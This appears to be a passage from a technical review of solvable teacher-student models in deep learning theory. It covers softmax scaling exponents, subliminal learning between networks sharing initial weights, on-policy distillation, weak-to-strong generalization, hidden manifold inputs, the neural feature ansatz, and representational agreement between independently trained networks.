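The theory assumes perpendicular teacher vectors, Gaussian inputs, noiseless labels, an initialization that treats all classes alike, and high dimension. In simulations, correlated inputs changed the early part of training but not the exponents late in training.

### Softmax inside the network

A language model also has a softmax in every attention head. In September 2026, Liu, Kangaslahti and Gore extended the theory to this case in *Emergent One-Third Scaling Law as Attention Tries to Concentrate*. Their network has a "gate" that uses a softmax to choose among eight value matrices, much as attention chooses among tokens. An ordinary softmax output follows the gate. The teacher's logits can be large in the gate, the output, or both.

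Across 192 students trained with different logit sizes and learning rates, the loss fell as τ^(−1/3) whenever at least one of the teacher's two softmaxes was sharply peaked. If only the gate was peaked, the output layer and the value matrices converged, while the gate's logits kept growing as τ^(1/3).

The explanation again assumes an aligned student, with the gate's weight matrix proportional to the teacher's. The gate is wrong mainly on inputs where its top two choices are nearly tied, and the share of such inputs falls as 1/β. Using the squared difference between probabilities instead of the Kullback–Leibler divergence changes the integral in the loss formula from 0.82 to 0.39 but leaves the exponent at 1/3. The exponent is provably the same for any loss that is zero only when the probabilities match and whose gradient stays bounded.

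In Pythia-12B, the logits of some attention heads grew roughly as τ^(1/3) late in training, while those of the output layer did not. To test whether the output softmax caused the slow fall in loss, a model with 160 million parameters was trained to match the logits of a trained copy, which bypasses that softmax. The output logits stopped growing, but the logits of some attention heads kept growing, and the error still fell roughly as τ^(−1/3) late in training. This rules out the output softmax as the only cause. The case for attention as a cause is weaker, because the theory ignores gradient noise and covers only a simplified gate, although variants closer to real attention behaved in the same way.

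## Trained networks as teachers

In the solvable models, the experimenter chooses the teacher's weights. In practice, the teacher is usually a trained network, such as a large model whose answers are used to train a smaller one. Its weights can be inspected, but nobody designed its features, and no short list of overlaps determines the student's error. The student may also start from the same weights the teacher started from, a case the solvable models mostly leave out because their students start from weights unrelated to the teacher's.

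### One step of imitation

In 2025, Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues reported that a student can pick up a teacher's abilities or preferences by imitating outputs that seem unrelated to those traits. They called this subliminal learning and proved a theorem that explains it when the teacher and student have the same starting weights θ₀.

Suppose the teacher takes one small training step on its own task, which changes its weights by Δ. The student, still at θ₀, then takes one gradient step to imitate the teacher's output on some input x. Let J be the matrix of slopes of the network's outputs on x with respect to its weights. The two networks' outputs on x differ by about JΔ, so for squared error and learning rate η the student's step is

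Δ_S = ηJᵀJΔ

and its inner product with the teacher's step is

Δ_S·Δ = η|JΔ|²

This is never negative for any x, and it is positive if the teacher's training changed its output on x. Since Δ reduces the teacher's loss on its own task, a small student step also reduces that loss or, to first order, leaves it unchanged.

A small linear network shows how this works. The network computes Wx and has two outputs, p·Wx for the task and q·Wx, which nobody trains. A training step on a task input x₁ changes W by c p x₁ᵀ, and this changes the untrained output on an unrelated input x₂ by c(p·q)(x₁·x₂). If the student imitates only that output, its own task output on x₁ changes by

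ηc(p·q)²(x₁·x₂)²

The squares guarantee that the student's task output moves in the same direction as the teacher's. If the student had different output weights p′ and q′, the factor (p·q)² would become (p·q)(p′·q′), which is as likely to be negative as positive. *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (Li, Ying and colleagues, 2026) derives the corresponding expression for nonlinear networks and shows that the number of untrained outputs limits how much can pass to the student.

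### Recognising digits from noise

Cloud and colleagues tested this on a classifier of handwritten digits with 13 outputs, ten for the digits and three auxiliary ones. They trained the teacher on the ten digit outputs only. The student started from the teacher's initial weights and was trained to match the teacher's three auxiliary outputs on images of random noise. Its training included no digit images or labels, but it classified more than 50% of the test digits correctly, compared with 10% by chance.

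The theorem covers only one step, and the slopes J change as training continues. In *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, Kitkana and Arora (2026) repeated the experiment over a full training run with 100 random seeds. The students' accuracy averaged 55.3% and ranged from 26% to 76%. At each step, they compared the gradient of the student's imitation loss with the gradient that would have improved its digit classification. The cosine between the two averaged only 0.0075 but was positive on 78% of the steps. When they removed the shared component from each update, accuracy dropped to 10.1%, while the imitation loss still decreased as before. The students' ability therefore came from many small updates in a fairly consistent direction.

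Chauhan and Shah (*Covert Trait Propagation Is Representation Alignment*, July 2026) examined which weights matter in networks with two hidden layers of 512 units. Freezing the student's first layer reduced its accuracy from 42.3% to 15.2%, while freezing its output weights reduced it only to 38.2%. But redrawing all the output weights at random reduced accuracy to chance. The student's digit outputs are never trained, so they are useful only if each hidden unit plays the same role as it does in the teacher.

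These numbers come from groups of five seeds. The unmodified experiment gave average accuracies of 42%, 54% and 64% in three such groups, so only large differences within a group mean much.

### Teachers that drift or disagree

The theorem assumes that the teacher has barely moved from the shared starting weights, so the effect should weaken as the teacher trains further away from them. Chauhan and Shah tested this by varying the teacher's learning rate. At a rate of 0.0001, the teacher reached 91.9% accuracy and the student 56.8%. At 0.01, the teacher reached 94.8%, but the student performed at chance, even though the teacher's auxiliary outputs carried almost as much information about the digits (1.79 bits) as they did at a rate of 0.0003 (1.84 bits).

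A teacher can also move too little. At a rate of 0.00001, the student reached only 43.2%, though the teacher was much worse too. *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) describes this trade-off. A teacher that moves further from the start is easier to tell apart from the student, which at first gives the student a clearer signal. Over many steps, however, the student can fit the outputs through changes unrelated to the teacher's ability.

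Chauhan and Shah also averaged the auxiliary outputs of several teachers, adding teachers with independently drawn starting weights:

| Teachers | Information about the digit in the averaged outputs | Student accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.84 bits | 64.3% |
| 2 | 2.00 bits | 34.8% |
| 3 | 1.95 bits | 24.3% |
| 5 | 1.84 bits | 19.8% |

They conclude that teachers with different starting weights represent the digits in incompatible ways, so the student cannot align with any of them. The amount of information isn't what limits the student. But averaging five teachers also cuts the contribution of the one that shares the student's starting weights to a fifth. The outputs of the other four differ from the student's largely because their starting weights were different, which has nothing to do with digits. Averaging also reduces the spread of the outputs, but restoring it made the student worse,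 at about 14%, so the smaller spread is not the cause. The experiment does not show whether the teachers interfere with each other or whether averaging only dilutes the useful one.

### Subliminal learning in language models

In the usual experiment with language models, researchers give the teacher a preference, such as for cats, and collect its answers to unrelated prompts. A student fine-tuned on these answers can acquire the preference. According to *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026), this happens most consistently when both models derive from the same model, but it can also happen when they don't, if the prompts cover a broad range of subjects. The theorem does not explain transfer in this second case.

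The effect in language models may also work differently from the one in digit classifiers. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) attributes the language-model effect to the student learning a fixed vector that shifts its hidden activity. Changing a digit classifier's biases can produce such a shift, but when only the biases were trained, its accuracy stayed near chance.

Students can acquire more than preferences from their teachers. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a teacher language model learned to predict the outputs of a small random network, and a student trained on filtered data from that teacher learned to predict them too. For all three random networks tested, the students predicted the outputs clearly better than always guessing the average would.

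### Distillation on the student's own text

In on-policy distillation, a student language model trains on text it writes itself, and the loss at each position pulls its next-token probabilities towards those of a fixed teacher. *Learning Dynamics of On-Policy Distillation* (Hong, Motwani and colleagues, 2026) compared two teachers for each of two students, which had 1.5 billion and 7 billion parameters. One teacher was a sibling, a model of the student's own size and family trained by reinforcement learning, and the other was a larger model of the same family. The students improved substantially at competition mathematics with the sibling teacher but hardly improved with the larger one.

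Hong and colleagues then measured whether each student had adapted to its own teacher. At a given position in a text, the student's tangent kernel describes how its scores for the possible next tokens move together when its weights change. The kernel's leading eigenvectors are the combinations of scores that training can change most easily. The teacher's correction at that position is a vector of how strongly the loss pushes each score up or down.

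For both teachers, Hong and colleagues saved the corrections computed before training. They then calculated the share of each correction's squared length that lay along the student's three leading eigenvectors, before training and after 50 steps. If a student turns towards its own teacher, this share should rise more for that teacher's corrections than for the other's. The table gives median changes in percentage points.

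| Student | Its teacher | Change for its own teacher | Change for the other teacher | 95% interval for the difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | sibling | +5.49 | +2.42 | +0.94 to +3.13 |
| 1.5 billion | larger | +1.06 | +1.00 | −0.29 to +0.05 |
| 7 billion | sibling | −0.23 | +0.07 | −0.33 to +0.27 |
| 7 billion | larger | +1.12 | +1.25 | −0.53 to +0.60 |

Only the small student with the sibling teacher turned preferentially towards its own teacher. The median difference at a single position was 1.79 points. This evidence is thin because each row is based on 160 positions from eleven texts, and Hong and colleagues did each training run only once because of the cost. The intervals reflect variation among the texts but not among training runs, so a second run of the same student could give a different result.

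The small student's kernel changed in the order that silent alignment predicts for linear networks. After 50 steps, its leading directions had turned but were no stronger, and by step 200 their strength had more than doubled. The 7-billion-parameter student with a sibling teacher also improved, but its leading directions barely turned, and the main change was a 25% increase in their strength. A student can therefore learn from its teacher by amplifying directions it already has.

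Another of their experiments has no counterpart in models with inputs from a fixed distribution. During on-policy distillation, a 1.5-billion-parameter student that had not been prepared for long reasoning reduced its loss from 0.58 to 0.07, but its accuracy on mathematics problems fell. The teacher's corrections first pushed the student to write longer solutions, which became incoherent. The student then learned to copy the teacher's uncertain predictions about incoherent text. Training on the teacher's own solutions beforehand helped. Final accuracy was 45.9% for a student given one pass over these solutions and 56.2% for one given four, although both began on-policy distillation with nearly the same accuracy.

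### Students that outperform their teachers

In most solvable models, the teacher's function is correct by definition. If the teacher only approximates some true function, a student that imitates it may end up closer to the true function than the teacher is. Collin Burns and colleagues found this in language models and called it weak-to-strong generalization. A strong model such as GPT-4 consistently outperformed the much weaker model that had labelled its training data.

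Medvedev, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Even in Random Feature Networks, Provably*, proved that weak-to-strong generalization occurs in networks whose hidden units have fixed, random incoming weights. Their teacher has few hidden units and fits the true function as well as those units allow. The student has far more units, and its output weights start at zero and are trained by gradient flow on the teacher's outputs alone.

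For example, suppose the true function is y = x₁, where x₁ has variance 1 and the other 1,000 input coordinates have variance 0.01 each. A linear teacher with 100 random hidden units can't respond to x₁ without also responding to the other coordinates. Its lowest possible error is about 0.083, of which 0.076 comes from the irrelevant coordinates.

The student learns the teacher's response to a coordinate of variance λ at rate λ, so after time t it has learned a fraction 1 − e^(−λt) of it. It picks up the response to x₁ a hundred times faster than the teacher's mistakes:

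| Time | Error from x₁ | Error from the other coordinates | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.043 | below 0.001 | 0.043 |
| 7 | 0.007 | below 0.001 | 0.007 |
| 100 | 0.007 | 0.030 | 0.037 |
| End of training | 0.007 | 0.076 | 0.083 |

A student that stops training at time 7 has less than a tenth of its teacher's error, but one that trains to the end reproduces the teacher, including its mistakes.

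This depends on an alignment condition. The true function must lie entirely in the span of the leading eigenfunctions of the student's kernel, which are the functions the student learns fastest. In the example, these are the input coordinates with the highest variance. If the true function instead depended on a low-variance coordinate, stopping early would remove the signal along with the mistakes.

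Most of the teacher's error must also lie outside the leading eigenfunctions. Medvedev and colleagues measure this with a number κ between 0 and 1, which is close to 1 when the teacher's units respond strongly to the leading eigenfunctions and weakly to everything else. If the student's kernel has a large enough gap between its leading eigenvalues and the rest, and training stops at the right time, the student keeps only about a fraction 1 − κ of the teacher's error. In the example, κ is about 0.91, and their bound on the student's error at time 7 is 0.008.

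There is a limit to how much the student can improve on its teacher. When the true function has variance one, the student's error is at least three quarters of the square of the teacher's error, no matter when training stops. For example, if the teacher leaves 90% of the variance unexplained, the student leaves at least about 61% unexplained. Even in a chain of students, each learning from the previous one, the error can't fall below a quarter of the square of the original teacher's error.

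For ReLU networks with inputs on a sphere, the leading eigenfunctions are low-degree polynomials. Medvedev and colleagues showed that the student's error can shrink at least as fast as the teacher's error to the power 1.49. In *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* (October 2026), Oliveira and Paquette raised the exponent to 2 for targets of a single degree. Both results assume that the random features behave like Gaussian variables, an assumption that simulations support. When a target mixes several degrees, the exponent can be below 2 because different degrees need different stopping times.

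### Starting weights and the solvable models

Sharing the teacher's starting weights lets the student skip the stage of learning that is slowest in the solvable models. In one of Chauhan and Shah's runs, training changed the teacher's first-layer weights by 41% of their initial length. If that change is perpendicular to the starting weights, each student unit typically begins with an overlap of about 0.93 with its corresponding teacher unit, compared with 0.04 by chance for 784 inputs. The student therefore doesn't have to escape a plateau or discover which teacher unit each of its own units should match. Zhou, Barbier and Goldt's ELU student, which they started near its teacher, likewise needed no specialization stage.

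The solvable models would also roughly predict that students with unrelated starting weights fail. The digit student saw 300,000 noise images, fewer than the d² ≈ 610,000 that a wide network needs to learn even the quadratic part of its teacher. More data would not be enough, because the student's hidden units could match the teacher's in a different order, and its untrained digit outputs would then read the wrong units. Students can still learn features without sharing their teacher's starting weights. Tian's students matched the features of a trained image classifier from independent starting weights, but they learned from the classifier's full output.

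Weak-to-strong generalization doesn't require a shared initialization either, since Medvedev and colleagues draw the two networks' hidden units independently. Their work confirms a result from linear networks trained on noisy labels, where the student learns the strongest modes before the noise and there is a best time to stop training. Here, the teacher's mistakes replace the label noise. The incoming weights are not trained, though, so these results concern features the student already has, not features it learns.

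For language models, the role of the starting weights is less clear. The larger teachers in the on-policy experiments could not have shared the student's starting weights, because their weight matrices differ in size from the student's. These teachers were also trained differently from the siblings, so the comparison cannot show which difference prevented their students from improving.

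## Natural data, where the teacher is unknown

When a trained network supplies the labels, researchers can inspect its weights. Photographs and text come with no teacher weights, because nobody can write down the function that turns an image into the word "cat", so researchers cannot compute the overlap matrix R. The inputs are also not Gaussian, so a few overlaps would not determine the error even if the teacher were known. Researchers have responded by building teacher-student models with more realistic inputs, extracting a substitute for the teacher from trained networks, and comparing students with one another.

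### Inputs on a hidden manifold

Most arrangements of pixels look like noise, and images fill only a small part of pixel space. Estimates of how many independent ways an image can vary give about 14 for the handwritten digits of MNIST, which have 784 pixels, and about 35 for CIFAR-10 photographs, which consist of 3,072 numbers. Goldt, Mézard and colleagues (2019), in *Modelling the influence of data structure on learning in neural networks*, built this property into a teacher-student model, the hidden manifold model. Each input starts as a list c of D independent Gaussian numbers, its latent coordinates. A fixed matrix F mixes them into N sums, one per pixel, and a fixed function f distorts each sum:

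u_i = (1/√D) Σ_r c_r F_ri

x_i = f(u_i)

The teacher computes the label from c, while the student receives only x. A teacher vector therefore has D entries and a student vector has N, so their inner product is undefined. Goldt and colleagues instead use the covariance, over random inputs, between a student unit's weighted sum and a teacher unit's. For ordinary Gaussian inputs, this covariance is the usual overlap.

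The inputs x are not Gaussian, but the weighted sums are jointly Gaussian when N and D are large and grow in proportion. This is Gaussian equivalence, and it makes the error depend only on covariances again. If f has mean zero and variance one, the student's sums behave as if each pixel were

x_i ≈ b u_i + √(1 − b²) z_i

where b is the first Hermite coefficient of f and z_i is independent Gaussian noise. If f is the sign function, b is 0.80, so 64% of a pixel's variance follows the latent coordinates linearly. The other 36% acts as noise, although nothing in the recipe for x is random once c is fixed.

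A student unit can average out most of this noise because many pixels depend on the same latent coordinates. For the sign function and small D/N, the noise left in a unit that imitates a teacher unit has about 0.57 D/N times the variance of the signal, which is under 1% at the ratio estimated for CIFAR-10. Some error therefore remains even when the student is the same size as the teacher and the labels are noiseless. Goldt and colleagues found that this final error rises with D/N and hardly depends on the learning rate.

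Some latent directions affect the pixels more strongly than others, so the training equations must track the overlaps separately for each eigenvalue of the matrix of inner products between rows of F. With N = 10,000, D = 100 and two units in each network, a single training run closely matched the numerical solution of these equations. All the overlaps stayed similar until about ten examples per input dimension, and then each student unit paired with one teacher unit, so the plateau and specialization both still occur with these inputs.

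Gaussian equivalence requires that no student unit's weights line up too closely with the generator's features, the rows of F. It also requires a large D, and 14 may not be large enough. *The Gaussian equivalence of generative models for learning with shallow neural networks* (2020) gives rigorous conditions for single-layer generators and reports experiments in which the theory also applied to deep, pre-trained generators.

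Goldt and colleagues looked for signs of specialization on real images by training students of several widths on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10. As in the hidden manifold model, the wider students first plateaued at about the error of a student with one hidden unit. Their error then fell further, and the widest student ended with the lowest error. The error curves show when extra units become useful, but not what those units respond to.

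They also repeated an experiment in which 100 networks with 4,096 hidden units each trained for a single pass over CIFAR-10 from different starting weights. Some images were easy, meaning nearly all the networks classified them correctly, and others were hard, meaning nearly all got them wrong. The hidden manifold model also produced easy and hard examples, while a teacher acting on Gaussian inputs did not. However, a teacher that read the structured inputs x directly produced them too, so the experiment supports the model's inputs but not its assumption that labels depend on latent coordinates.

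### Means, then covariances, then the rest

Gaussian equivalence cannot hold throughout training if the labels depend on properties of the inputs that a Gaussian lacks. Refinetti, Ingrosso and Goldt (2022), in *Neural networks trained with SGD learn distributions of increasing complexity*, show how it fails in a single sigmoid unit that separates two classes. Two input coordinates come from one of two rectangles, depending on the class, and the other coordinates are Gaussian noise. When the weights are small, one can expand the gradient in powers of the weights. The leading term turns the unit towards

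w ∝ m

where m is the difference between the class means. The next term brings in C, the covariance within the classes:

w ∝ C⁻¹m

This is Fisher's linear discriminant, which gives less weight to directions in which each class varies a lot. The unit therefore has to change direction between the two stages, as a linear student does when its inputs have unequal variances. A correction that depends on fourth-order statistics that are zero for Gaussians then moves the unit towards the best boundary.

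The Gaussian theory predicted the unit's test error correctly until training time reached about ten, after which the prediction and the real error diverged. A unit trained on Gaussian data with the same class means and covariances stops at Fisher's discriminant, while one trained on the real data reaches zero error. The unit's boundary is a straight line throughout training, so this sequence differs from the one in *SGD on Neural Networks Learns Functions of Increasing Complexity* (2019), where networks start with an essentially linear classifier and later learn more complex ones.

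The expansion does not carry over even to two-layer networks, so Refinetti and colleagues tested the idea on deeper ones by substituting the data. They used four imitations of the CIFAR-10 training set:

- Gaussian noise around each class mean, with equal variance in every direction.
- Gaussian noise with each class's own mean and covariance.
- Images from ten generative networks, one trained on each class, whose means and covariances match the originals.
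- Images that Preetum Nakkiran and others had earlier sampled from a diffusion model and labelled with a pre-trained classifier.

They needed generative networks for the last two because no distribution has, for example, prescribed statistics up to third order and zeros for every higher order. They then trained copies of a network from the same starting weights, one on the real images and one on each imitation, and tested all of them on real images. As long as a copy trained on an imitation scores as well as the copy trained on real images, the latter has gained nothing from whatever that imitation lacks.

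For ResNet18, a standard convolutional network, the copy trained on Gaussian images with the right covariances matched the original for about 50 steps, or an eighth of a pass over the data. The copy trained on the ten generators' images matched it for about 1,000 steps, and the one trained on diffusion images for about 2,000. The order was the same for four other architectures, including a vision transformer, and for a ResNet18 pretrained on another image collection, ImageNet.

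The ladder is less exact above the covariances because nobody controlled the third-order statistics of the generated images. Those images are more realistic imitations, but their statistics are not necessarily correct up to third order. Equal test accuracy also does not prove that two networks have learned the same features. The result means that solvable models with Gaussian inputs can describe the start of training on photographs, but by the time a ResNet18 has seen 6,400 images, it has started to use information that those models leave out.

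### Average gradients in place of a teacher

If the labels are y = f(t·x), the gradient of the label with respect to the input is f′(t·x)t, which points along t for every x. Multiply this gradient by its own transpose and average over inputs, and the result is a multiple of ttᵀ, a matrix that reveals t. For several hidden directions, its eigenvectors generally span the teacher's subspace. With natural data the true function is unknown, but the trained network is a function that one can differentiate. Radhakrishnan, Beaglehole and colleagues (2022), in *Mechanism of feature learning in deep fully connected networks and kernel machines*, proposed that in a trained network f with first-layer weights W₁,

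W₁ᵀW₁ ∝ G, with G = (1/n) Σ ∇f(x) ∇f(x)ᵀ

where the sum runs over the n training inputs. G is the average gradient outer product, and the proposed relation is the neural feature ansatz, an ansatz being an educated guess at the form of a solution. Later versions raise G to a power, often 1/2.

We can derive the power from linear networks. In a balanced two-layer student that has learned modes of strength 3 and 1, the layers share each mode's strength equally, so W₁ᵀW₁ has eigenvalues 3 and 1. G has eigenvalues 9 and 1, so W₁ᵀW₁ matches its square root. With L layers, the same argument gives the power 1/L. Tansley, Massart and Cartis (2025) proved this for linear networks of any depth in *On the Neural Feature Ansatz for Deep Neural Networks*. If the output weights start much larger than the incoming ones, the eigenvalues of W₁ᵀW₁ have the ratio 9 to 1, and the right power for two layers is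 1. Tansley and colleagues also proved that with weight decay, unbalanced networks approach the 1/L rule.

The evidence from nonlinear networks is strong, but the match is approximate. Radhakrishnan and colleagues trained ReLU networks to recognise neckties, smiles, rosy cheeks and stubble in photographs of faces, and the correlation between the two matrices ranged from 0.970 to 0.998. In networks with five hidden layers trained on 121 data tables, the median correlation was above 0.85. In those runs, they initialized the first layer near zero and subtracted the initial weights before comparing the matrices.

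They also tested what the matrices implied about a network that detected lipstick with 90.8% accuracy. The largest diagonal entries of both matrices were at the eyes rather than the lips. Accuracy fell by 3.7% when they gave every test face the same lips, and by 27.2% when they gave every test face the same eyes. This confirms that the network relied on the eyes, but it is weaker support for the ansatz, because G is computed from the trained network and cannot be used to predict what a network will learn.

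A procedure that needs no network comes closer to that. It fits a kernel method to the data, computes G for the fitted function, stretches the inputs along the leading directions of G, and repeats. *The Features at Convergence Theorem* (Boix-Adsera, Mallinar and colleagues, 2025) reports an average accuracy of 85.1% for this method over 120 tabular datasets, compared with 83.7% for the same kernel without the stretching, a modest gain that comes from G alone.

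Boix-Adsera and colleagues nevertheless object that the ansatz has no derivation, so nobody can tell when it will fail. Their alternative follows from the fact that the gradient is zero when training has converged. With weight decay of strength μ, and with g_i for the gradient of example i's loss with respect to the input, multiplying the zero-gradient condition by W₁ᵀ gives

W₁ᵀW₁ = −(1/(nμ)) Σ g_i x_iᵀ

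This holds exactly for any layer that multiplies its input by a weight matrix. In ReLU networks with five hidden layers, trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10, the relation generally fitted the weights better than the ansatz did. Boix-Adsera and colleagues also constructed training problems in which the ansatz's matrix is nearly uncorrelated with the actual weights, and Tansley and colleagues give nonlinear networks that fit their data arbitrarily closely but violate the ansatz. But the relation requires weight decay and doesn't apply to a network that is still training, whereas Radhakrishnan and colleagues proposed the ansatz for the whole of training. When Boix-Adsera and colleagues used their formula to stretch the inputs of the kernel method, the accuracy was 85.2%, practically the same.

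Most of the disagreement is about how exact the ansatz is. *Emergence in non-neural models* (2024), which uses it, reports that the similarity of the two matrices is typically high but below 1 and depends on the initialization, architecture, data and training. Simon and colleagues call the rule "heuristic and inexact" but often strikingly accurate for the leading eigenvectors. As a substitute for the teacher, G is therefore best used to find the few most important directions.

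Even an exact version could not show specialization, because rotating the hidden units does not change W₁ᵀW₁. The wide students that Zhou and colleagues studied already match the teacher's W₁ᵀW₁ on their plateau, before any unit specializes. G can therefore be used in place of the teacher's subspace, but not its individual units.

### Agreement between independently trained networks

Two students can also be used to check each other. If each has the same overlap with an unknown teacher vector and their errors are independent, the overlap between the students is the square of that value. An overlap of 0.64 between the students therefore implies that each has an overlap of 0.8 with the teacher. This estimate fails if the students share errors. Radhakrishnan and colleagues trained a network on photographs of trucks with a gold star in one corner and planes with a black star, and it used only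 the star. Two such networks would agree with each other because both relied on the star, even though it has nothing to do with trucks.

Umar and Laio (2026), in *Signal-to-Noise Ratio and Sample Size Govern Representational Alignment in Neural Networks*, calculated the agreement for a linear teacher with one output and noisy labels. Two linear students with two layers train to convergence from small weights, each on its own n examples. Let α be n/d, the number of examples per input dimension, and S the variance of the teacher's output divided by that of the noise. The correlation between the students' learned directions is

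ρ = S / (S + 1/(α − 1)) for α > 1

ρ = αS / (S + 1/(1 − α)) for α < 1

These expressions also equal the squared cosine between either student and the teacher, so the argument from independent errors is exact here. The table uses a noise variance of 1. Its errors are mean squared differences from the teacher's noiseless output, calculated with the standard theory of linear regression.

| Examples per input dimension | Agreement ρ, S = 1 | Agreement ρ, S = 5 | Error, S = 1 | Error, S = 5 |
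|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.17 | 0.36 | 1.5 | 3.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.08 | 0.30 | 9.1 | 9.5 |
| 1.1 | 0.09 | 0.33 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.83 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.98 | 0.11 | 0.11 |

Agreement between two students disappears at α = 1, the interpolation threshold, where each student has just enough parameters to fit every noisy label and does so with extreme weights. Adding data can therefore make the students less alike before making them more alike.

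Umar and Laio conclude that agreement is decoupled from generalization, because at two examples per dimension (α = 2), students of the stronger teacher (S = 5) agree more than students of the weaker one (S = 1) but have the same error. This conclusion depends on how error is measured. Relative to the variance of the teacher's output, the error is 1 for S = 1 and 0.2 for S = 5, and for any α above 1 the agreement is exactly 1/(1 + relative error). Their claim is better supported for nonlinear networks. When they trained a linear and a ReLU student on the same data from the linear teacher, the ReLU student usually had the higher error, yet its hidden layer predicted the linear student's hidden layer better than the reverse.

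For these comparisons, Umar and Laio measured how well being nearest neighbours in one network's hidden layer predicts closeness in the other's. ReLU students showed the same dip at the threshold, although their agreement did not fall to zero. Convolutional networks trained on separate parts of CIFAR-10 also showed the dip, and their agreement fell as more labels were replaced with random ones. However, each pair of convolutional networks started from the same weights. Shared starting weights alone can align hidden units, as in the digit students that learned from noise images, so part of the measured agreement may not come from the data.

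Simon and colleagues review wider evidence of agreement, including a finding that as language models improve, their internal representations become more similar to those of vision models. They add that this convergence depends heavily on how similarity is measured, and that nobody has settled which measure is right.

### What solvable models are worth

Simon and colleagues count solvable models as one of five strands of an emerging theory of deep learning. The others are limits such as infinite width, simple empirical laws, theories of training settings such as the learning rate, and regularities shared by very different networks. They compare solvable models to the hydrogen atom, which is far simpler than most matter but taught physicists what to look for. They concede that each nonlinear model captures only "a slice" of learning and that no framework unites them.

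Critics reply that this theory has mostly explained effects people already knew about and has given little help to people who build frontier language models. Some conclude that the missing part is a theory of data. They argue that if sophisticated theories of the learning process still can't account for large models, the explanation must lie in the structure of text and images. Simon and colleagues answer that both theories are necessary, and that understanding the building blocks can be useful long before anyone can explain a whole language model.

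The best evidence for the theory is its prediction about learning rates. In standard networks, the best learning rate changes with width, so engineers have to search for it again at each size. The analysis of infinitely wide networks shows how to scale the initial weights and the learning rate with width so that hidden features keep changing by a similar amount, rather than barely changing as in the lazy regime. With this scaling, the best base learning rate (the value before scaling) should stay the same across widths. In transformers trained on Wikipedia text, the best base rate fell with width under the standard scaling and stayed nearly constant under the new one. Engineers can therefore tune the learning rate on a small model and reuse it for a large one.

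Critics accept this example but note that a toy model of linear layers gives much of the same scaling, which does little to undermine solvable models. The more serious limitation is that the prediction concerns how fast features change, not which features the network learns. Simon and colleagues also say the theory does not fully explain why the method works at practical widths.

On a quadratic loss, a gradient step with learning rate η along a direction of curvature h multiplies the distance from the minimum by 1 − ηh, so training becomes unstable once h exceeds 2/η. In three architectures trained on CIFAR-10 with the full dataset at each step, the largest curvature of the loss rose to about 2/η and hovered there, for each learning rate tried. The quadratic model gives the right value but does not explain why the curvature rises. Researchers found the effect by measurement before they had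 a theory of it.

The argument for a theory of data can be tested on the imitation images of Refinetti and colleagues. The early results support it, because the class means and covariances alone were enough to reproduce the early accuracy of five architectures. Later in training, a fully connected two-layer network did better on real photographs if it had trained on Gaussian images than if it had trained on the ten generators' images, while LeNet, a small convolutional network, did better with the generators' images. A theory of data alone cannot explain why the better training set depended on the network.

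Neither side can yet predict the scaling-law exponents of realistic networks from measurements of the data and the architecture. Simon and colleagues regard such a prediction as a decisive test. The substitution test also hasn't been run on the systems that the critics care about. Refinetti and colleagues left ImageNet to later work because it would need a generative model for each of 1,000 classes, and they suggested also trying natural language.
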